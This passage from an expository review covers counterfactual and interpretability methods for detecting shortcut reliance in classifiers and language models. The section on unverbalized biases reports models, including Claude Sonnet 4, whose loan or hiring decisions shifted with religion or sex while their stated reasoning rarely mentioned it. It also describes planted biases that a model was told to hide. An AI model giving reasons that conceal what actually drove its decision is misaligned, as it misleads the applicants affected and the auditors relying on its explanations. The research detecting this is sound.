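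Researchers can also patch in two directions, which correspond to removal and insertion. In noising, they copy values from an altered prompt into a normal run to see which components are necessary for the usual answer. In denoising, they copy values from the normal prompt into an altered run to see which components are sufficient to restore that answer.

The two methods therefore miss the same things. If either of two components is enough for the answer, as in the watermark-or-shape classifier, noising only one changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the answer. If both components are needed, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and that both apply only to the kinds of prompts used.

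A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer without being the whole mechanism. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects what the earlier component did. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe a component found by patching as "the" mechanism, even though other routes might work equally well.

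### Backups and counterweights

Redundant components exist in language models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, completes a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, contribute most to producing "Mary". Removing all three changes the score margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

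Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like a useless component in every measurement of that component in the intact network. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing a component u grows after the main components S have gone:

growth = (effect of removing u after S) − (effect of removing u alone)

Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network. The AUC fell to about 0.40 when the researchers first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method works only if the researcher already knows which components to remove.

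For shortcuts in photographs, the auditor usually knows which other cue to cover, because the main cue should be the object itself, here the horse. In the 90 photographs with both cues, removing the watermark flips no predictions. If the auditor covers the horse first, the model still predicts "horse", and removing the watermark then flips all 90 predictions. A rectangular patch would be better than one that follows the horse's outline, because the outlined patch would leave the horse's shape in the picture.

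It isn't settled that components such as these eight heads are dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are mostly counterweights, which already oppose the main component in the intact network. When the main component's signal disappears, so does the opposition, and this looks like a repair. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false, and varied the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. Their formula for another component's contribution is

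E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. The number "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and a counterweight has a negative γ (gamma). A backup that switches on should stay flat up to some point and then rise, but the measurements lay close to a straight line. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads in GPT-2 small that the test could reach followed the formula, all of them as counterweights.

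This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these components, although a gentle curve could fit nearly as well as a line. Counterweights are easier to find than dormant backups because they have a measurable effect before anything is removed. In both cases, the effect of removing one component understates what that component does.

### The hiker and the boulder

Another of Mueller's objections is that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive along a chain of causes, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

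Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that are together enough to ensure that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. The first is that A can bring about every value B might take, and the second is that B lies on every path from A to C. The boulder example fails the second condition because the boulder affects the hiker's survival directly as well as through the ducking. Neural networks will usually fail it too, because so many paths go around any one neuron.

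An auditor could easily make this mistake with a watermark. Suppose that adding a watermark activates a unit that raises the score for "horse" by 2, but the watermark also covers a patch of grass that would itself have added 2. Removing the watermark then leaves the score unchanged. The watermark does activate the unit, and the unit does raise the score, but the output doesn't depend on the watermark in this photograph. Tracing these effects therefore can't replace editing the photograph and rerunning the model.

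The opposite mistake is to discard every component that has little effect on the output on its own. Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. Marks and colleagues had already used a sparse autoencoder to map the features involved. Their map contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading to it.

Mueller ran the same method again with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's next word. With almost 600,000 features to consider, removing each in turn would have taken too long, so the method estimates the effect of a removal as

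effect ≈ (slope of the target with respect to the feature) × (0 − the feature's current value)

The missing steps then appeared. Some features in layer 0 respond to particular numbers, some in layer 1 to lists of numbers in any order, and some in layer 2 to increasing lists. In a parallel chain, early features respond to commas and later ones only to commas within lists of numbers. Mueller also found a feature for numbered citations, which may only reflect the examples used. Mueller traced one feature in a tiny model and labeled the steps by hand, so the result shows that the usual filter can hide intermediate steps but not how often it does.

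Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones, and keeping some components that affect only other components. More varied data would help distinguish causes that usually occur together, and a separate test set would show whether the findings generalize. Researchers could catch redundant causes by testing sets of components, adding one component at a time because there are too many combinations to test them all. Mueller also suggests building small models with known redundancy to check whether a method finds it.

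Mueller argues that some kinds of feature may be redundant more often than others, which would bias the omissions. This weakens the case for accepting a few missed causes when there are so many to search. The bias is very plausible for shortcuts. A shortcut is useful in training because it accompanies the label, so it usually appears together with the real features, which are often sufficient on their own.

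It is less clear how common strict overdetermination is inside large models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect more often add up, so removing any one of them measurably changes it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats these additive connections as a separate type, "adder", alongside "and" and "or".

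### Looking inside doesn't always give one answer

An internal analysis may also fail to distinguish the three versions of the horse classifier that counterfactuals can't tell apart, because several different explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and examined every possible circuit (a subset of its units and connections). They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. They also looked for places in the network that behaved like the steps of two different XOR algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

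Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer. It is hard to say what this implies for large models, where nobody can list all the circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also obtained different circuits by varying reasonable choices in the analysis, but found that they were not interchangeable. An auditor who finds a circuit that contains no watermark detector therefore shouldn't conclude that the model has none.

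Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic response that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That is a reasonable standard for an audit, but it judges an explanation by the model's behavior rather than by how the model works.

### When the test creates its own route

An internal edit can also change the answer through a route that the model never normally uses. Even patching may create a combination of values that no input produces. It still seems safer than setting values to zero or adding noise because, as *MIB* (2025) explains, each component takes only values that it would have on some input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often put networks into unnatural states.

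In one small example, a layer passes four numbers to the next layer. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs zero in all four cases. A common type of edit adds the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input of class B. This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's output to 0.5, and the network classifies the input as A. The edit works through a unit that is never active for real inputs of class A, so it doesn't show how the network normally recognizes that class.

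Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent routes like this in four language models, so they knew which edits depended on them. In one task, the models chose between "he" and "she". When Liu and Chen trained an edit to produce the desired answer on this task, 81–100% of its successes came mostly through the planted routes, except in a version where the routes kept every neuron within its normal range. Checking whether the edited values lay near natural ones didn't help. Two standard distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46 on this task, worse than guessing. Optimizing for a changed answer causes the same problem here as in the search over pixels.

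Liu and Chen did better by checking the later layers. They restricted each neuron to its range on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUC of at least 0.82, again except where the planted routes kept every neuron within its normal range.

The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. The share was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, but there Liu and Chen had prevented the edit from using the directions that normally carry the information. That restriction makes false successes more likely, so the 30% shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary patching.

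### Isn't behavior what counts?

Someone who only wants to detect shortcut reliance could reply that these misdescriptions don't matter, because reliance concerns only changes in the output. On this view, two models with the same outputs rely on a shortcut equally, whatever happens inside them.

The horse classifier supports this reply. Removing the watermark changes the label on 10 of the 100 marked photographs, and adding it to zebra photographs changes the label on all of them, whether the model checks the watermark first, the shape first or both at once. All three versions would mislabel the same marked zebras in use. The removal test made the watermark look unimportant because it covered only half of the relevant behavior. The insertion test covered the other half without requiring anyone to examine the model's internals.

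The reply is weaker when the audit covers only some of the relevant inputs. Suppose a fourth version labels a photograph "horse" if it has a horse shape or any white text in a corner. It agrees with the others on all 1,000 horses and on every zebra, marked or unmarked, but it would also label a zebra "horse" if the camera had printed the date in the corner. This is a difference in behavior, so a counterfactual can reveal it, but only if the auditor tries a date stamp or the search happens to add some other text. An internal analysis might find a unit that responds to text in general, and the auditor could then add date stamps to a few zebra photographs to test whether the classifier relies on them.

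## Can counterfactuals expose shortcuts in language models?

Text is easier to edit than photographs. An auditor who suspects that a model reacts to the word "never" can delete the word and rerun the model, without needing an image generator or a blurred patch. But deleting a word usually changes what the sentence means.

### What is different about text

The 2017 search changes the input in small steps, but a word can't be changed by a fraction. Programs for text therefore swap whole words and rerun the model, or have a language model rewrite the passage.

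Researchers also don't agree on how to measure the distance between two texts. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use two measures. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The other is

closeness(x, x′) = 1 − editdistance(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|)

where the edit distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements, and |x| is the length of the text. Counted in words, "I always liked it" and "I never liked it" have a closeness of 0.75, although they mean the opposite. "I have been fond of it all along" shares few words with the first sentence but means much the same. Which text counts as nearest depends on the measure.

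A small edit can also change the correct answer. Removing the watermark from a photograph of a horse doesn't change what it shows, but adding "not" to a film review may make it negative. If the model's answer changes as well, the counterfactual is valid and perhaps minimal, but it reveals no shortcut. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) give an example from a medical exam question about a heparin dose. The medical model MedGemma changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, and MedGemma correctly doubled its answer. A test for shortcuts needs edits that remove the cue without changing the correct answer.

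Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A single changed answer may therefore be due to chance.

### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated such a test for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Both models are far smaller than today's chatbots, but earlier research had established which shortcuts they use, so the results could be checked against those findings.

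The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any example, such as "the hypothesis contains a word from this list of negations".
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and a program merges duplicates. On MNLI this reduced 625 candidates to 172.
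3. The program tests whether each pattern goes with a label, first on one part of the data and then on another. It keeps the ten best patterns.
4. It screens the classifier on examples where the cue and the correct label disagree.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The program runs the code again to confirm that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
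6. The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit.

The screening step uses examples such as a hypothesis that contains "never" but doesn't contradict the premise. A classifier that relies on negation will label too many of these as contradictions. The standard two-proportion test measures this:

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Here r₁ is the share of the n₁ counterexamples that the classifier labels as contradictions, r₀ is the share among n₀ examples without the cue, and r is the share in both groups combined. If the classifier labels 60 of 400 counterexamples (15%) and 160 of 2,000 examples without the cue (8%) as contradictions, z is 4.4. Ravuru and Srivastava require a one-sided p-value below 0.01, which corresponds to a z of about 2.3, so this cue would meet their threshold.

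Passing doesn't prove that the classifier uses the cue, because sentences with negation may resemble contradictions in other ways. The final step therefore measures

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

The cue counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

All ten cues passed the screening for both classifiers, and the edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

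| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
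| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a cue can predict a label very well in the data without the model exploiting it. That is true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it because the result is inconclusive. BERT's average drop is about the same as for negation, and it failed the test because there were only 27 pairs. With the same average and spread, 93 pairs, the number available for the length cue, would have been enough to pass.

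### Did the edits remove only the cue?

A person audited 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. For natural language inference, 45 of 50 kept the label. The five failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If one edit in ten changed the correct label, and the classifier followed each change with full confidence, that alone would lower the average probability by 10 points, more than the whole effect for negation. The true contribution is probably much smaller, since the changes were subtle.

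Both classifiers received the same edits. For the three cues confirmed only for BERT, BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points and RoBERTa's by less than 3. If the edits had changed the correct answers, RoBERTa, the more accurate classifier, should have reacted as well. BERT's reliance on these three cues is therefore fairly well supported.

The word-overlap results are harder to interpret because GPT-4o has to rewrite most of a sentence to leave no more than two words in common, and a classifier might be less sure of any heavily rewritten pair. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested both classifiers on HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat this shortcut. When the hypothesis only rearranged words from the premise and didn't follow from it, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. Yet the t-statistics for the overlap edits were almost the same for both, which suggests that part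 of the drop comes from the rewriting. RoBERTa still relied on the shortcut to some extent, though, as it was right on only 30% of the examples where the hypothesis copied an unbroken stretch of the premise.

One remedy is to rewrite each text a second time. *RATE* (2024) does this to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. If UNMASK did the same, GPT-4o would remove the overlap and then restore it in a second rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites would cancel much of the effect of rewriting, because GPT-4o would have produced both.

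An edit can also leave the shortcut in place. In a published example about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis is that "no one knows this construction style", and the edited version is that temples "cannot" use the style because it is "unknown". The program marked the negation as removed because its word list includes "not" and "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that responds to negation in general would respond to both versions, so this edit would understate how much it relies on negation.

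### When the cue is part of the task

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on film reviews, where it found words such as "terrible" and "superb". Of the cues with enough examples to test, the edits confirmed none of five in one dataset and none of eight in another. They expected this, because a sentiment classifier should use such words. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative wording, which is enough for BERT to give the same answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that BERT ignores the word, although the paper suggests this in one place. Overdetermination is again the cause, but here it helps the auditor by keeping the test from flagging words that carry the meaning.

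The results for toxic comments are harder to interpret. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, the edits confirmed all ten cues for both classifiers. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. Religious words are a plausible shortcut, because people often mention religions in hostile comments and a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as hostile, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

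These figures also overstate the effect of single cues. When a comment contained several of the ten cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so the 43 points for religious words may include the effect of insults in the same comments. In a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others, every cue except interjections still passed for BERT.

### One attribute across many prompts

BERT learned from labeled examples, so one can check whether a cue predicted the labels. This is rarely possible for a chatbot asked to judge loan applications, because it learned from an enormous body of text rather than a table of past loans. Counterfactuals can still show that its decisions depend on something that shouldn't matter, but one can usually only guess whether this dependence began as a shortcut in the training data.

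In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding on job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. Another language model read 30 inputs from each task and proposed attributes that might affect the decisions. For each attribute, it wrote two versions of every input tested, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A judge then discarded 42% of the proposed attributes because the edits also changed other things.

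The pooled test counts only the pairs in which the decision differs. Let D⁺ be the number of inputs accepted only with the attribute, and D⁻ the number accepted only without it. McNemar's test uses

(D⁺ − D⁻)² / (D⁺ + D⁻)

which is large when the changes go mostly in one direction. Arcuschin and colleagues also correct for the number of attributes tested, since some would pass by chance.

In one example, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of about one in a million. These two figures imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favor of the minority religion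 and 130 against it.

A simple count of flips, like the one in a Counterfactual Frequency table, would have given 14% here. Much of that is presumably chance, which McNemar's test removes by comparing the number of flips in each direction. But this comparison also misses an attribute that helps some applicants and harms equally many others.

Purkayastha and colleagues added descriptions such as "A 45-year-old Black male" to 150 medical exam questions and compared six models' answers with their answers to the original questions. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. They don't report how often an answer changes when the same question is asked again, so it is unclear how much of the 20.3% is due to race or sex. Some descriptions also didn't fit the case, because the program that added them could put a 45-year-old at the start of a case about a newborn.

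### Influences missing from the stated reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that the models don't mention. They call a bias unverbalized if the model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of those pairs.

Sex was the most consistent influence of this type. In hiring, five of the seven models favored women by about 3 to 5 points, and the effect had the same direction in the other two tasks. The procedure also found influences that earlier researchers hadn't tested by hand. QwQ-32B favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for languages, and two Gemma models favored loan applications written in a formal tone.

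To measure how much the procedure misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a Gemma model through its instructions. The procedure found the bias in 34 of the 40 cases where they told the model to hide it. It missed the other six because the judge misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias. When the model stated its bias openly, the procedure correctly did not flag it in any case. But planted biases are probably easier to find than natural ones, because the instructions can make them strong.

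Several natural effects are also less certain than their p-values suggest. A third of the reported effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero even though they passed a stricter test, possibly because the intervals ignore the pairing of the two versions.

Finding no unverbalized biases can also be misleading. The procedure found none in Grok 4.1 Fast on the admissions task, mainly because the model mentioned nearly every demographic attribute. In the loan task, the model sometimes called these attributes irrelevant, which the procedure still counts as mentioning them. A model could therefore pass by writing that race doesn't matter, even if race affected its decision.

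*Walk the Talk?* (2025) similarly compares the measured effects of edits with the reasons in a model's explanations. It estimates the effects with a single statistical model for the whole dataset, so evidence from one question informs the estimates for others.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked for a reason directly. Their models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a formula to thousands of earlier choices:

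logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute with the largest contribution matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

The gap is smaller than it looks. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its main attribute favors that option, so a model that gives a sensible reason for its actual choice can't match that attribute. If all the matches come from the 80.4% of choices that the formula predicted correctly, the agreement rate for those choices is about 76%. Some of the remaining disagreements will be near ties between two attributes.

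### Starting from odd behavior

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start with behavior that looks wrong rather than with an attribute. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an AI agent picks out an unexpected behavior. The agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses to each version, and compares how often the behavior occurs.

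In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

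This comes close to a shortcut in the original sense. Programmers usually call the ends of a range "max" and "min", so the names are a good guide to what most code does, but here they were wrong. The correct answer after the edit is also unambiguous, which is an advantage of code over ordinary prose.

Karvonen and colleagues judge other methods only against the measured effects of the edits, not the agent's explanations of them, because they expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They tested whether three tools that read a model's internal values helped an AI agent predict which edits would change the behavior. None did better than reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cue and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them.

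### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less work. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on counterfactuals the models wrote themselves. For example, a model that predicted a patient had heart disease would be asked to change the patient's details so that it would predict no heart disease. The researchers then gave the model the altered case in a new conversation to check whether its prediction changed.

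To check minimality, they needed to know the smallest change that would have worked. For ordinary text nobody can compute this, because there are too many possible texts. They therefore built three small tables that contain every combination of a few features:

| Prediction | Features | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Age, education | 1,920 |
| House price above $1.5 million | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
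| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

They turned every row into a sentence and recorded the model's prediction for it. Every allowed counterfactual is a row in the table, so the true minimum is simply the nearest row with the opposite prediction. They measured distance as the average change across the features, each divided by its range. The excess distance is then

excess = d(original, model's counterfactual) − d(original, nearest valid counterfactual)

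When the prompt didn't mention minimality, OpenAI's o3 always produced a valid counterfactual, but it changed the features more than necessary. The average excess was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. With four features, an excess of 0.42 is like moving one feature across its whole range and another across two thirds of its range. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest value of all four features in 46% of cases. Pooling these counterfactuals would suggest that every feature matters, which is true of almost any model of house prices.

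When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. Average validity on the income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30%, and o3's was around 40%. The valid edits were now very close to the minimum, with an average excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any table.

Shifts in the decision boundary when the question is reworded seem to explain few of the failures. Mayne and colleagues tested 50 versions of the income question on Llama 3.3 70B. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed with every version. They also report that the models can calculate the distance correctly. The models seem unable to predict their own answers to slightly different cases.

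### Why a second study looks more hopeful

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews and pairs of sentences like those in MNLI, then edited each text to reverse their own answer. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. This trend can't continue for long, because the roughly six doublings from one billion to 70 billion parameters already add up to more than 70 points.

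The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because their tasks require different information. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" is usually enough to reverse the verdict on a film review, and any model with good English can make that change. To make a minimal change to an income case, a model needs information that general knowledge doesn't supply, such as whether its own answer switches at age 34 or 38.

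Kalyvas and colleagues also measure minimality differently. They compare the edited text with the original, and don't claim to have found the smallest possible edit. In a review of 500 words, an edit that replaces ten words has a closeness of 0.98 even if replacing one would have been enough. Replacing "good" with "atrocious" is a small edit by this measure, but it may move the review far past the decision boundary. The excess distance in the tables would reveal both problems.

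Model size also matters. The open models that Mayne and colleagues tested had at least 27 billion parameters, so their study provides little evidence about the small models whose low scores form the lower end of the trend. Among the models they tested, they found no clear link between general ability and success.

Testing a model's edited reviews on other models would show how much of the improvement is self-knowledge. If the edits change the other models' answers just as often as the model's own, it has learned how to write a convincing negative review rather than where its own decision boundary is.

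Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to identify the key evidence for its answer before editing the text. The edits were then smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but fewer of them changed the model's answer, so the explanations looked better but described the model less well. For an auditor, overlap with human evidence is a doubtful goal. If a model judged reviews by the name of the director, changing the name would be the most informative edit, but it would count as a mistake under the overlap score.

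In the medical test, the six models produced valid counterfactuals in only 25.3% of 900 attempts. MedGemma did best with 63.3%, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. These rates aren't comparable with the others, because each counterfactual had to lead to one particular answer among several, and another language model had to rate the change as realistic. The target answer was always the first option that differed from the original answer. For the heparin question that was double the dose, but it could equally have been "cannot be calculated", which no small change to the patient would make correct.

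### Newer models and ordinary explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and the test used ordinary explanations instead of self-generated counterfactuals. It measured whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a similar case:

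gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 25% of the possible improvement. The similar cases were real rows from the same datasets that differed in at most two features, and the predictors were other language models.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. They helped 2 to 4 percentage points more than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer, which is weak evidence that models have some information about themselves that isn't available from outside.

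In 5–15% of cases, however, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle doesn't fit both answers, though one pair of answers can't establish a general preference for sparing women.

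Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations help people and language models predict a model's answers, but the size of the benefit depended on how they constructed the similar cases. Explanations that score well on one set of edits may therefore not help with another.

### A prediction and its test

A model's statement "I would have approved the loan if the income had been $5,000 higher" is a prediction about its own behavior. Researchers can test it by running the altered application in a new conversation, several times if the answers vary. If the decision changes, the counterfactual is as good as one from any other source. If the decision stays the same, the prediction was wrong, but income may still matter, since a $10,000 increase might have changed the decision.

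An auditor can therefore use a model's own counterfactuals as a quick list of suggestions, as long as someone tests each one on the model before counting it. Because the models change more than necessary, undoing each part of a successful change in turn also helps. But the list will probably leave out some of the most important cues. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom mentioned religion when religion changed its decision on a loan, so there is little reason to expect it to suggest changing the applicant's religion.

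## Can people find a shortcut they did not suspect?

An auditor who tests only model-generated cues will miss any that the model leaves out. Most tests on images only confirm a cue that somebody has already named. To discover a shortcut, people have to find a cue that nobody had in mind, starting from a model and some data.

Researchers often suspect a particular shortcut before they make any counterfactuals. Hinns and Martens could count watermarks only because they had added a model that detects them, and RoentMod adds whatever condition the user types into the prompt. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, the researchers chose to redraw each X-ray from the other view. They trained classifiers at ten strengths of correlation between view and disease. The share of answers that changed when the view was redrawn rose with the correlation, while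 the share that changed after random edits made without a generator stayed flat. But the experiment couldn't have revealed any cue other than the view.

If a search starts from the model's answer, nobody has to name a cue beforehand, but someone still has to look at the results and recognize what they have in common. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, Bender and colleagues avoid this step by having the teacher judge only whether a picture still shows a horse.

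### A tag, a stripe and a blur

An early test of discovery used other kinds of explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, worked with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks on images in which one class carried a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network f really relied on the cue, they defined a spurious score:

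score = P(f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

Here j is the class that had the cue in training. In this insertion test, the score is 0.9 if adding the tag to 1,000 unmarked X-rays from other predicted classes changes the prediction to j for 900 of them. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

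They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept scores (how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images) and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They did not test counterfactuals. For heatmaps, they measured similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays.

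| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Spurious network on marked images, and an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | Spurious and normal networks on unmarked images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | Spurious and normal networks on marked images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

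The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained one, but hardly showed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. With the simplest method, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the spurious network and 0.56 for the normal one, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a network relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. The middle row supports this less clearly than they suggest. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' heatmaps differed noticeably even on unmarked images. But two normal networks might differ as much, and someone auditing a single network has no second set of heatmaps for comparison.

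The other explanations more clearly required the user to suspect the shortcut already. Concept scores revealed the tag only if the user had supplied it as a concept, and they did not reveal the blur even when the user had supplied it. Rankings of training images helped only if the user began with an image that contained the cue.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no hint. The table shows the median ratings.

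| Explanation | Normal, no hint | Normal, hint | Spurious, no hint | Spurious, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
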